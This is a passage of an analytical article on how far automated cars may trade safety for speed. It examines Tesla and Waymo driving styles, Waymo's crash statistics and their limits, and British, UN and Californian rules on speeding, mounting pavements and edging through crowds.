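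In another case, a Tesla ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's own data confirm that driver assistance was on. That alone doesn't show which driving style the driver had chosen or whether the car failed to detect the sign.

NHTSA's investigation may not provide the missing comparison either. In its December 2025 letter, the agency asks for 33 pieces of information about each incident, including the software version, the car's mileage and any warnings to the driver, but not the selected driving style. The violations it lists do not include speeding.

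Tesla's customers probably drive enough for the company to compare the two styles' crash rates itself. If cars crashed once per million miles in Standard and 20% more often in Mad Max, about 430 million miles in each style would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 1% of the 2.9 million cars with FSD drove 30 miles a day in Mad Max, they would cover that distance in about sixteen months.

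The analysts would still have to separate the effect of a driving style from differences in who uses it and where. Drivers in a hurry may choose Mad Max more often, and may use it mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Comparing the same drivers on the same roads in different styles would remove much of this problem. Software updates offer another test, because an update that makes Standard faster changes the speed of many cars without their drivers choosing it. Tesla would have to account for whatever else the update changed.

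## Waymo's move from timid to assertive driving

Waymo publishes much more detailed crash figures than Tesla, so its record is better for studying the effect of a change in driving style. Its robotaxis long had a reputation for hesitating. In 2025, people around San Francisco noticed the cars starting more quickly, passing more tightly and breaking traffic rules. Waymo's managers confirmed that they had deliberately made the cars more assertive, and said the change had made the cars safer.

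### Google's cautious cars and the bus

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project. In a 2009 test, one of the project's cars got stuck at a four-way stop because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward. The Week retells the episode from Richtel and Dougherty's *Google’s Driverless Cars Run into Problem* (2015) and quotes an expert who complained that "the car is too safe".

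In November 2015, a motorcycle officer in Mountain View, California, pulled over a Google car for driving too slowly (Korosec, 2015, *Here’s What Happens When Google’s Self-Driving Car Drives Too Slow*). The car was going 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Should driverless vehicles break the law to increase safety?* A driver stuck behind it would have lost 47 seconds a mile compared with driving at the limit.

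Google was already trying to fix this by teaching its cars to cut corners, creep forward at stop signs and pause less often (Fortune, 2015). Chris Urmson, who led the project, had called them "a little more cautious than they need to be". Human drivers had rear-ended the Google cars in 12 of their 16 minor accidents. That doesn't prove that caution caused those crashes, because a car that almost never hits anyone will mostly be in crashes where others hit it. But Brandon Schoettle, a University of Michigan researcher, told reporters that automated cars sometimes slowed or stopped where a human driver might not, which surprised the drivers behind.

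On 14 February 2016, a Google car moving at 2 mph to get around some sandbags struck the side of a bus doing 15 mph, according to *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016). Nobody was hurt. According to Google's monthly report, quoted by Worth, the car had detected the bus but predicted that it would give way because the car was in front. The BBC's *Google self-driving car hits a bus* reports that the test driver had made the same assumption and did not intervene. Google accepted some of the responsibility.

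Under RSS, a car that pulls into another vehicle's path must leave that vehicle room to brake. At 15 mph, the other vehicle needs about 17 metres, using the first set of values in the Mobileye section. The Google car, moving at 2 mph, could also have stopped within about 30 centimetres, but it presumably still expected the bus to slow down. Google then changed the software so that its cars would treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield (Business Insider's *Google's self-driving cars learned an important lesson about driving near buses* (2016)). The change corrected that prediction, but the cars still relied on predictions in general.

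### "Confidently assertive"

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who took a San Francisco Chronicle reporter on a ride, gave an early account of the newer style. SFist reports that he saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness" in the cars. At one crosswalk, the Waymo started rolling before the pedestrian had finished crossing (Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*).

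David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, told the Chronicle that assertive driving makes a car more predictable because it does what people expect other drivers to do. In Bindley (2025), *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic and that Waymo had to make them "confidently assertive" to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

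Bindley also collected people's observations of Waymos. Two Waymos changed lanes simultaneously in a tunnel where the driver behind them had never seen anyone change lanes. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off at the same time as the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, said they now pass other cars more closely than a human driver would. Jeffries used to avoid taking them downtown, after one sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

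These behaviours affect safety very differently. Setting off beside another car may add little risk, since cross traffic has to wait for that car anyway. Passing closely leaves less margin if a door opens or a cyclist swerves. Changing lanes without a signal breaks a rule and saves no time, so it looks more like an error than a driving style.

The early start at the crosswalk saves a little time and adds a little risk. If the pedestrian still has one lane to cross, about 3.5 metres, the car saves two and a half seconds by not waiting. After accelerating gently for one second, it is moving at 2 m/s and can stop in less than a metre, so a pedestrian who turns back for a dropped glove is probably safe if the car detects the movement at once. But at the exchange rate in the insurers' section, the time saved justifies only one death in a billion such starts. Crash figures also leave out the alarm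 that pedestrians feel. Marc Schreiber told Bindley that it was alarming when a Waymo accelerated just after he had walked past the front of it.

### The double yellow line

Ludwick argues that some rule-breaking is justified because traffic rules can conflict. A driver must not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic. When a delivery truck blocks the lane, a human driver crosses the line to go around it, and Waymo's cars now do the same. Ten years earlier, Google had programmed its cars never to cross a double yellow line.

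Passing in the opposite lane is a much better trade-off than the early start. A car that would otherwise wait three minutes saves a dollar's worth of time at the official values, enough to justify a risk of one death in 14 million passes, before counting injuries. If a queue has formed behind the car, the benefit is several times larger. The risk can also be very low if the car can see far enough along the opposite lane and crosses only when that lane is clear.

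The argument doesn't cover everything people saw. One night in September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, watched a Waymo make a U-turn at a no-U-turn sign, though no other rule required the turn. The officers stopped the car but had no way at the time to cite a driverless vehicle. A Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker and promised to look into it.

How a company reacts to a behaviour is a useful clue to whether it chose that behaviour. Waymo defends crossing the yellow line but apologised for the U-turn, so the car may have missed or misread the sign. One San Francisco resident said a friend had seen a Waymo roll through a stop sign, and Waymo replied that it designs its cars to stop completely. If the story is true, that was also a failure, unlike Tesla's rolling stops, which engineers had programmed. A policy trained on examples of human driving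 can also pick up a bad habit, which falls between a choice and a failure because the company chose the training method but not the habit.

### Yielding at crosswalks

The complaint that Waymos don't yield predates the reports of a new driving style. In December 2024, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post tested them at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. He would step onto the crosswalk, look at the approaching car and wait to see whether it would stop. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that in one week, more than a dozen cars failed to stop.

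That count shows that the behaviour was not a rare fault, but to compare it with human driving we would also need the number of cars that did stop. Human drivers in the study of junctions without signals failed to yield about half the time. A dozen failures would be worse than that if there were 20 crossings, and much better if there were 100. The count also comes from one person at one place.

Waymo's explanation suggests that the cars had detected Fowler. The company said that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Such software classifies a person who steps out and then pauses to check on the car as waiting. The car goes, the person stays put, and the prediction appears to have been right. Fowler objected that a company's confidence in its predictions should not override a law that protects pedestrians. On Waymo's account, the behaviour results from a design choice,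 although the company may have chosen only to predict pedestrians' intentions, without specifically choosing to pass people who are waiting.

This also complicates the game of chicken, in which pedestrians take advantage of a car that always stops. Fowler learned that he couldn't count on the car to stop, and concluded that people are safer inside an automated vehicle than near one.

Waymo's cars nevertheless had only seven crashes that injured a pedestrian over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 93. The two findings are compatible because a car that drives past a pedestrian waiting at the edge of its path takes their turn and delays them, but normally hurts nobody. Waymo can therefore have an excellent crash record while shifting some of the delay from its passengers to pedestrians.

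### Failures that don't come from a driving style

Several of the best-known incidents since then have little to do with assertiveness. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars kept driving past stopped school buses. Schools in Austin had reported 19 violations, according to MotorBiscuit, and Waymo promised a software fix. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update had caused the problem, according to *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026). Waymo declined to address her suggestion directly.

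Waymo issued a recall to fix the problem, so it evidently didn't want its cars to pass stopped school buses. The assertive style could still have contributed. A car that has learned to go round stopped delivery trucks has to distinguish them from stopped school buses, and a mistake has worse consequences if the car generally waits less. No published evidence shows whether the style contributed.

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that documented hundreds of alleged incidents from police reports, lawsuits, city complaints and videos. The allegations include Waymos entering construction zones, driving into flooded streets, getting in the way of emergency crews and failing to yield to pedestrians. The company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles over the flooding and suspended its freeway service in four areas while it reconsidered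 how the cars handle roadworks. Driving into floodwater is a misjudgement of the road rather than a deliberate choice to accept more danger to save time. Waymo told CNN that the incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

Other incidents come from too much caution. On 20 December 2025, less than three weeks after Bindley's article compared the cars to New York taxis, a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymos stopped at junctions with dark traffic lights, and some blocked others. Waymo had designed its cars to treat such junctions as four-way stops, but a car may first ask remote staff for confirmation, according to a company explanation quoted by Stanford CIS. In May 2026, a reader in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) still described the cars freezing at minor obstacles and causing traffic jams. Waymo made its cars bolder in familiar situations,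 but they can still be timid in unfamiliar ones. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that unfamiliar situations keep arising as the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond.

The hardest case to classify is a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board has opened an inquiry. Driving style could have contributed even if the sensors worked perfectly. A car that needs eight metres to stop from 20 mph, as in the Tesla section, needs five from 15 mph. A defensive driver might choose the lower speed near a school, where a child could run out from behind a parked car.

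### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with those of human drivers.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
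| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports NHTSA requires, regardless of fault. For the human rate, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

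Crash rates matter because Waymo's fleet is growing so fast. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that the company's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while crashes per mile fell, and that most were minor.

The best independent check is the IIHS study behind the 68% figure in the first section. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 977 incidents involving automated vehicles from several companies and judged, for each genuine crash, whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers.

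In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than human drivers', but that figure is based on just two Waymo crashes. In San Francisco it was 35% lower, about half the overall advantage. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that this may reflect inconsistent police reporting, and the study's injury figures support that explanation. Waymo's injury crash rate there was about 76% lower, and people are presumably more likely to call the police when someone is hurt.

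However, the study covers July 2021 to December 2024, so the most thorough outside evidence that Waymo's cars are safe comes from before people noticed the new driving style.

### Before and after the change

Waymo doesn't appear to have published a date for the change, which probably came gradually through software updates. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* covers the first 56 million miles, essentially all of which came before the change. The table compares those results with the current totals.

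| Crashes compared with human drivers | First 56 million miles | All 271 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | −85% | −95% |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions | −96% | −96% |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | −92% | −93% |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | −82% | −86% |
| Injury crashes with motorcyclists | −82% | −82% |

None of these figures got worse, even though about four fifths of the miles in the last column came after the first period. The junction figure is the most relevant because junctions are where a car takes gaps, claims its turn and creeps forward.

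But it is based on only the 15 injury crashes Waymo has had with other vehicles at junctions. If human drivers' rate stayed the same throughout, three or four of these happened in the first period and about a dozen in the later one, as we would expect if Waymo's risk per mile had not changed. With so few crashes, chance variation is large enough that the risk could also have doubled or halved.

Airbag crashes are more common, but Waymo's figures for them are inconsistent. One of its worked examples gives 34 such crashes in 71.1 million miles. The current total is about 80, which would mean the rate has halved since then. But according to EVMagz, Waymo reported 79% fewer of these crashes than human drivers by 96 million miles, in June 2025. That implies a total of about 33, fewer than at 71.1 million miles, so Waymo has probably changed how it counts them. Measured from June 2025, the rate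 fell from about 0.34 to 0.27 per million miles, a drop that could easily be chance.

Waymo's more assertive cars are also much safer than the average driver on the same streets, at least by Waymo's method of comparison. Waymo has had roughly 183 injury crashes in all. Even if every one had happened during the 175 million miles it drove after June 2025, the rate would be 1.04 per million miles, 72% below the human rate.

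### Why the overall rate can't isolate the change

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers doesn't show whether the change in driving style made them safer or more dangerous. Suppose the cars now have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles but would have had 0.5 with the old style. Waymo could still truthfully report 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the figure would have been 87% without the change. Over 175 million miles, the new style would have caused about 30 more injury crashes.

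Comparing Waymo with its own past doesn't solve the problem either, because other things changed at the same time. If better sensors and software cut crashes by 20% while more assertive driving raised them by 20%, the total would hardly change. The mix of cities also changed. Phoenix, where Waymo's injury rate is 0.56 per million miles, accounted for 48% of the miles up to June 2025 but 26% of those since. The share from Los Angeles, where the rate is 0.86, rose from 17% to 29%. This change in mix would raise the overall rate even if the cars drove exactly as before.

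An effect limited to one manoeuvre is even harder to detect. Suppose the new style doubled the risk of a manoeuvre that accounts for 5% of injury crashes, raising the overall rate by 5%. Waymo would need almost 10 billion miles in each style to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. When its total reached 170 million miles, Waymo said it was driving just over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it would need about 47 years for each style.

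Margines' claim about predictability could be easier to test. If assertive cars surprise the drivers behind them less often, those drivers should run into them less often. Rear-end crashes are Waymo's weakest category, with 88 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, and they make up nearly half of its injury crashes. In the IIHS study, other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though with only 13 cases that difference could be due to chance. If other drivers rear-ended Waymos at a clearly lower rate after the change, that would support Margines' claim, particularly if the rate fell in each city separately.

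### What outside researchers make of it

Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, because a safe record with old software is little evidence that the new version is safe. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, also doubted that combining several versions in one comparison is fair. Waymo answers that dividing the miles into smaller portions weakens the statistics, and that safety researchers routinely group different versions of a technology. Grouping versions is reasonable for measuring the effect of robotaxis as a whole, but less helpful for judging one deliberate change in how they drive.

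Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, prefers to count deaths. When Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles, they had been in two fatal crashes, neither of which the company directly caused. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles per death. But two crashes are far too few for a comparison, because the true rate could be anywhere between one per 18 million miles and one per 525 million. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

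Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because they have no passengers to injure. Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. This can't explain the whole difference, because airbags go off in empty cars too, and crashes that set off an airbag are also 82% rarer.

Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a car "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh told Claims Journal (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026) that Waymo's cars are never drunk or distracted and, as far as IIHS knows, don't speed. Those advantages would remain if the cars took shorter gaps, so a company could give up a good deal of margin and still compare well with the average driver.

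Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, wants people to judge these cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video" (Smart Cities Dive). That is good advice for deciding whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. But videos and complaints can reveal changes in driving style that don't appear in crash totals, such as a car no longer waiting for pedestrians to reach the kerb. They can't show how often this happens or how much danger it adds.

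Waymo probably has better evidence than it has published. Trent Victor, its director of safety research, says that every major update goes through road tests, simulations and a readiness review. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* describes a method the company could use to compare its old and new driving styles. In 2022 Waymo compared its software with a model of a sober driver who never looks away from the danger, using simulated versions of real fatal crashes. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Running both driving styles through the same simulated encounters would remove the differences between cities and years, although the result would depend on how realistically the simulated people behaved. Waymo told the Chronicle that its data showed the more human behaviour was safer, but SFist's writer had not seen those data.

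Data on near misses would also help, since near misses are far more common than crashes and occur in the situations that a new driving style affects first. In 2026, Arizona lawmakers proposed requiring companies to report them to regulators, but the bill failed to advance.

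## Britain's question: may an automated car speed, mount the pavement or edge through a crowd?

Tesla and Waymo changed how their cars drove before answering questions about it, whereas Britain consulted the public first. In 2018 two official law-reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, asked whether an automated car should ever exceed the speed limit, drive onto the pavement or edge through pedestrians.

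The Commissions offered these questions as examples of a larger problem. FiveAI, a British software developer, had called for a "Digital Highway Code", a machine-readable set of traffic laws including exceptions, such as when a car may cross the centre line to get round an obstruction. The Commissions thought this would be extremely difficult to write, and cited a US experiment with one of the simplest traffic rules, the speed limit. A person drove at the limit for just over an hour, and 52 programmers then wrote software to count the speeding violations in the recording. The programs' counts ranged from 0 to 932, largely because the programmers chose different tolerances and disagreed about when one offence ended and the next began.

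The Scottish Law Commission's published analysis of the responses gives these results:

| Should an automated car be allowed to… | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass? | 124 | 70 said yes |
| Mount the pavement to avoid a collision? | 124 | 64 said yes |
| Mount the pavement to keep traffic flowing? | 124 | 46 said yes |
| Exceed the speed limit within the police tolerance? | 123 | About 60 said never, and a similar number said sometimes |
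| Edge through pedestrians? | 125 | About 60 were strongly against and about 30 in favour |

Many replies came from companies and campaign groups, so the figures don't measure public opinion. They are more useful for showing which reasons for taking a risk respondents found acceptable.

### Speeding within the police tolerance

British police guidelines generally recommend a fixed penalty only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The Commissions asked whether automated cars should have the same leeway. They listed three possible reasons: to get out of danger, to avoid braking sharply when the limit drops, and to keep traffic moving.

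Amey, an infrastructure company, gave an example of when an automated car might need to speed. The car is overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway when it detects a broken-down vehicle ahead in its lane, and it may have to speed up to get past the lorry in time. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS) replied that developers should program cars to avoid getting into such situations.

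The second reason is weak for a car that knows where the limit changes. Slowing from 60 to 30 mph at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 135 metres. If the car starts slowing that far before the sign, it is down to 30 mph when it gets there, without braking sharply, and loses about five seconds compared with a car that starts slowing at the sign.

Of the reasons for letting automated cars speed, traffic flow is the one that trades safety for time. Driving at 35 mph instead of 30 saves 17 seconds a mile but, by the power model in the insurers' section, raises the risk of a fatal crash by 59% to 85%. Transport Canada argued that letting automated cars slightly exceed the limit could still improve safety in mixed traffic, because differences in speed between vehicles contribute to crashes. Zurich, an insurer, pointed to the A9 in Scotland, which became safer after the speed limit for lorries rose from 40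 to 50 mph. That example supports raising a limit for every driver when it is too low, but it doesn't support letting automated cars break it.

PACTS also argued that the police tolerance exists because speed-measuring equipment is imprecise and officers want to concentrate on serious offenders. Neither reason applies to software that can hold a set speed. Transport Systems Catapult, a government-backed research centre, warned that manufacturers competing for customers would treat any tolerance as the new limit.

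Motorists were more willing to allow speeding. In a poll of 2,201 people by the RAC, a British motoring organisation, 68% would let an automated car exceed the limit within the tolerance if it helped traffic flow, and 85% if it was in the interests of safety. But both questions assumed that speeding would bring these benefits, which was the point in dispute. The poll also surveyed drivers, not the pedestrians who would face the faster cars.

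### Driving onto the pavement

The law on pavements already has exceptions, but they are unclear. The Road Traffic Act 1988 excuses a driver who leaves the road to save a life or deal with a similar emergency. The Highway Act 1835, which still applies in England, has no explicit exception, so in practice drivers rely on prosecutors' discretion.

Most respondents who would let a car mount the pavement wanted it to have the same options as a human driver. The replies suggest that people accept the risk more readily when it may save a life than when it saves time. Even Wayve, which develops automated driving, opposed mounting the pavement to help traffic flow.

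The case for swerving to avoid a collision is weaker than its 64 supporters suggest. Transport Systems Catapult reported that swerving would very rarely be the best response on 30 mph urban roads. A car that hits a kerb at speed may burst a tyre, and its sensors may not detect someone coming out of a garden. Braking is usually better, and it doesn't shift the danger to people on the pavement.

A ban on mounting the pavement would cause the most delay on narrow streets, where two vehicles may be unable to pass unless one puts a wheel on the kerb; otherwise one has to reverse. The Confederation of Passenger Transport, which represents bus companies, suggested a limit of about 5 km/h for any car on the pavement. At that speed, a car that reacts in a quarter of a second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops within half a metre. The remaining danger is mainly to someone the car fails to detect, or to a blind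 pedestrian who doesn't expect a vehicle there. In a poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 28 people, 80% of those who replied, said automated cars should never mount the pavement.

Several respondents, including the Crown Prosecution Service, would leave the decision to a human on board. This doesn't settle the question for robotaxis, where it matters most, because they may have nobody on board who can drive.

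### Edging through a crowd

The third question came partly from the argument that a car needs a credible threat to get through a crowd. Fox repeated this argument in a response to the consultation. The Commissions also mentioned a trial in which pedestrians deliberately obstructed automated minibuses once every three hours. Obstruction at that rate is a nuisance but far from the gridlock the theory predicts, although people may behave differently once such vehicles are common.

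Many respondents were shocked by the question. They worried especially about people who are blind, deaf or unable to move away quickly. The Freight Transport Association would allow a car to edge past people who were moving, but not towards people who were stationary. That rule would protect a casualty lying in the road, an example the Commissions had raised, but it would also let a group stop the car by standing in front of it.

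The question's wording probably increased the opposition. The Commissions asked about edging forward so that "a pedestrian who does not move faces some chance of being injured". This combines two kinds of driving that Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, distinguished in its reply. One is moving forward to encourage people to give way, and the other is deliberately touching someone who doesn't. A car creeping at 1 m/s can stop in about a third of a metre, so it can encourage people to give way and still plan to stop before contact. FiveAI also said that a car may be able to edge through a crowd safely. The 60 strong objections are therefore clear evidence against programming a car to risk hitting people, but they don't show that those respondents would also ban slow creeping.

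### What the Commissions concluded

*Automated Vehicles* (2022), the final report of the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, rejects a digital rule book with a precise rule for every situation, because nobody can predict every situation. It recommends a forum where developers, regulators and the public would discuss how road rules should apply to automated cars. The forum would advise the government but could not change the rules. Of 75 respondents, 71 supported the forum and none opposed it. Mobileye, however, maintained that its RSS model could be the basis of a precise code.

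The Commissions also asked how safe automated cars should be overall. Of 89 respondents, 24 chose "safer than the average human driver" and 22 chose "as safe as a competent and careful human driver". Five chose as safe as a human driver who does not cause a crash, and the rest proposed variations or something else. The Commissions decided that the choice of standard was a political one for ministers.

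During the whole project, which included three consultations, nobody argued that the economic or social benefits of automated cars would justify more deaths or injuries on the roads. This rules out a fleet that is more dangerous than human drivers, but still allows a car to take extra risk at one junction if the fleet remains safer overall.

The Commissions recognised a problem with an overall standard that only required automated cars to match average human driving. The cars could occasionally drive as badly as a drunk person and still meet it. Society treats a death caused by a drunk driver as a crime, but crashes caused by equally bad automated driving would become an accepted part of the system.

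### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Parliament adopted a standard stricter than the human average. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so "safely and legally". The two words have separate definitions:

- A vehicle travels safely if it meets an "acceptably safe standard". In judging this, the minister must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles.
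- It travels legally if it has an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction.

The Act also gives the minister two aims in writing the statement. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and they should make Britain's roads safer. Because both apply, an overall improvement in road safety does not excuse a car that drives less safely than a careful and competent person. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers.

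The legality test makes it hard to authorise a car that deliberately breaks traffic rules, even when doing so adds almost no danger. A car programmed to roll through stop signs, as Tesla's once were, would commit an infraction every time the conditions arose. So would a car programmed to drive at 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. But the test allows an acceptably low risk of infractions, so a minister could authorise a car that very occasionally mounted a kerb to let an ambulance through.

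If an authorised car commits an infraction, the minister may change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation but doesn't have to. The Commissions had recommended this kind of discretion because they wanted a regulator to find out why each infraction happened before choosing a penalty, instead of fining the company automatically. So Britain has no list of permitted exceptions, and a company that programs an exception into its cars must rely on the regulator to accept its reasons afterwards.

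None of this applies yet. The part of the Act that contains these tests was not in force in June 2026, and the minister can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement. The government published a draft of the statement on 17 June and took comments until 9 September, according to the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) reports that the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027. Ministers aimed to have the detailed regulations ready by the second half of 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

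### Whether delay counts

The draft statement in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists ten principles, none of which mentions delay or traffic flow. The first requires cars to follow traffic law, including speed limits. The fourth requires them to adapt to road and weather conditions and "maintain safe margins". Others cover vehicle control, hazards and emergency services.

A car that holds up traffic could still fall short of some principles indirectly. The fifth principle requires cars to behave in ways other road users understand, and drivers may not understand why a car has stopped at an empty junction. One respondent to an earlier consultation warned that a standard above careful and competent driving might make cars so cautious that human drivers around them became more aggressive. But that warning concerns safety, and the draft gives no weight to delays that harm nobody.

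Delay could also count in official tests of the cars. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval agency to adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. Officials will first use the adapted framework for commercial pilot schemes and expect it to support authorisation later. Learner drivers can fail for undue hesitation, such as repeatedly refusing safe gaps at a roundabout. If the adapted framework keeps that fault, an overcautious car could fail too, though the examiner would be judging the car's competence rather than measuring how long it delayed other people.

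### Giving up an advantage down to the human level

The draft sets the safety standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. If a car is twice as safe as such a driver, may its maker give up the extra safety to save time?

By the power model, the car could go 19% faster before it was as dangerous as the careful driver, or 26% faster with the lower exponent for towns. It could not exceed the speed limit, because of the legality test, but careful drivers often stay well below the limit. If a careful driver would pass a row of parked cars at 20 mph in a 30 mph zone, the automated car could pass them at about 24 or 25 mph and, in theory, be just as safe. It could also take shorter gaps, which is legal as long as nobody has to brake dangerously.

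The Act's second aim, safer roads overall, further limits this trade. In an invented example, average drivers have 10 injury crashes per 100 million miles, careful drivers have 6 and the automated car at its safest has 3. If the car gives up its whole advantage over careful drivers and replaces 100 million miles of average driving, crashes fall from 10 to 6. But cheap robotaxis may also attract people who would have taken a train or stayed at home. If that adds 70 million miles, the cars have 10.2 crashes, and the roads are slightly less safe than before. At the safest setting, they would have had 5.1. A maker could therefore match careful drivers mile for mile while its fleet worked against the Act's second aim.

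The sixth principle is harder to reconcile with trading some safety for progress. It requires a car to seek to "minimise risk" to its occupants and other road users. Read literally, this would stop a car from choosing the riskier of two manoeuvres to save time, however safe that manoeuvre was. Like any demand for zero risk, it would also rule out driving altogether, so the phrase must allow some balance between risk and progress, but the draft doesn't define that balance. The principle also warns against a disproportionate increase in risk for any group, which could rule out the faster pass by the parked cars if most of the added danger fell on children stepping out between them.

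The government's choice of evidence may matter more than either phrase. It decided against a numerical crash target, partly because Britain has too few automated cars to measure their crash rate, and proposed to assess how the cars behave instead. Under a crash target, a maker could cite its car's quick reactions and good record to justify driving at 25 mph. An assessor looking at behaviour would see a car going faster than a careful person would. The government accepts that some automated driving "may look and feel different to a human", so the assessor might allow for better sensors. But a standard based on behaviour makes it harder to trade a safety advantage for speed than one based on results.

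The draft also gives two reasons for not requiring more than careful and competent driving: nobody has defined a higher level, and the government expects that requiring one would delay authorisation and its safety benefits. Some respondents found the proposed level unambitious for machines that never tire. A higher standard would leave makers less spare safety to give up, but they would still have to decide what to do with any that remained.

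### Germany, the UN and California

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving took a firmer position in 2017, placing the protection of people above all other utilitarian considerations. It found licensing justifiable only if automated cars were expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Taken strictly, the priority on protecting people forbids adding any risk to save time. The licensing condition is looser, because a car could give up much of its safety advantage and still cause less harm than human drivers do.

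A draft UN regulation on automated driving systems sets a standard close to Britain's. It requires these systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and manufacturers must also show that their systems are free from unreasonable risk. In June 2026 the British government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it, and cited consistency with it as a reason not to set a higher standard at home. "Unreasonable" raises the same difficulty as "minimise", because whether a risk is reasonable may depend on what people gain from it.

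California has concentrated on what happens after a violation. The officers who stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in 2025 had no way to cite it. Since July 2026, police have been able to give the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which it must pass on to the state's motor vehicle department. These notices could show whether a fleet often breaks a particular rule, but a manufacturer can't learn from them in advance whether its cars may cross a double yellow line to get round a delivery truck.

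### Written rules for exceptional situations

In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) argues that US regulators should require such answers in advance. NHTSA warned in July 2026 that driverless vehicles were repeatedly getting in the way of police and other emergency crews, and later that month said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. Tsipursky wants those standards to cover situations in which the usual rules conflict with directions from emergency crews, temporary road layouts or the safety of people outside the car.

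Under this proposal, each manufacturer would identify such situations, then demonstrate what its car does in each one and what happens when the car's confidence is lower. The rules would specify when the car may act alone, when it must slow or stop, and who can override it. Remote staff would have defined powers, and the company would log how they used them. The public would get a plain-language summary covering topics such as blocked lanes, school buses and cyclists.

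This is less ambitious than the digital rule book the Commissions rejected, because it covers a list of predictable exceptions and requires a safe default for everything else. It would also have helped with the pavement question. A company could state that its car mounts a kerb only to let an emergency vehicle pass, at no more than 5 km/h and with a clear view of the pavement, and a regulator could test that claim.

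Tsipursky does not discuss how much danger a car may add to save time, and a written rule alone wouldn't settle that. Even if a company clearly described how its cars edge through a crowd, the regulator would still have to decide whether to allow it. Some of the most important choices would also be hard to write as exceptions. The gap a car accepts when it turns across traffic is part of ordinary driving, so a company could shorten it by half a second without changing its list of exceptions.

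## Who may be put at risk for whose time: the Munich planner and the ethics of small risks

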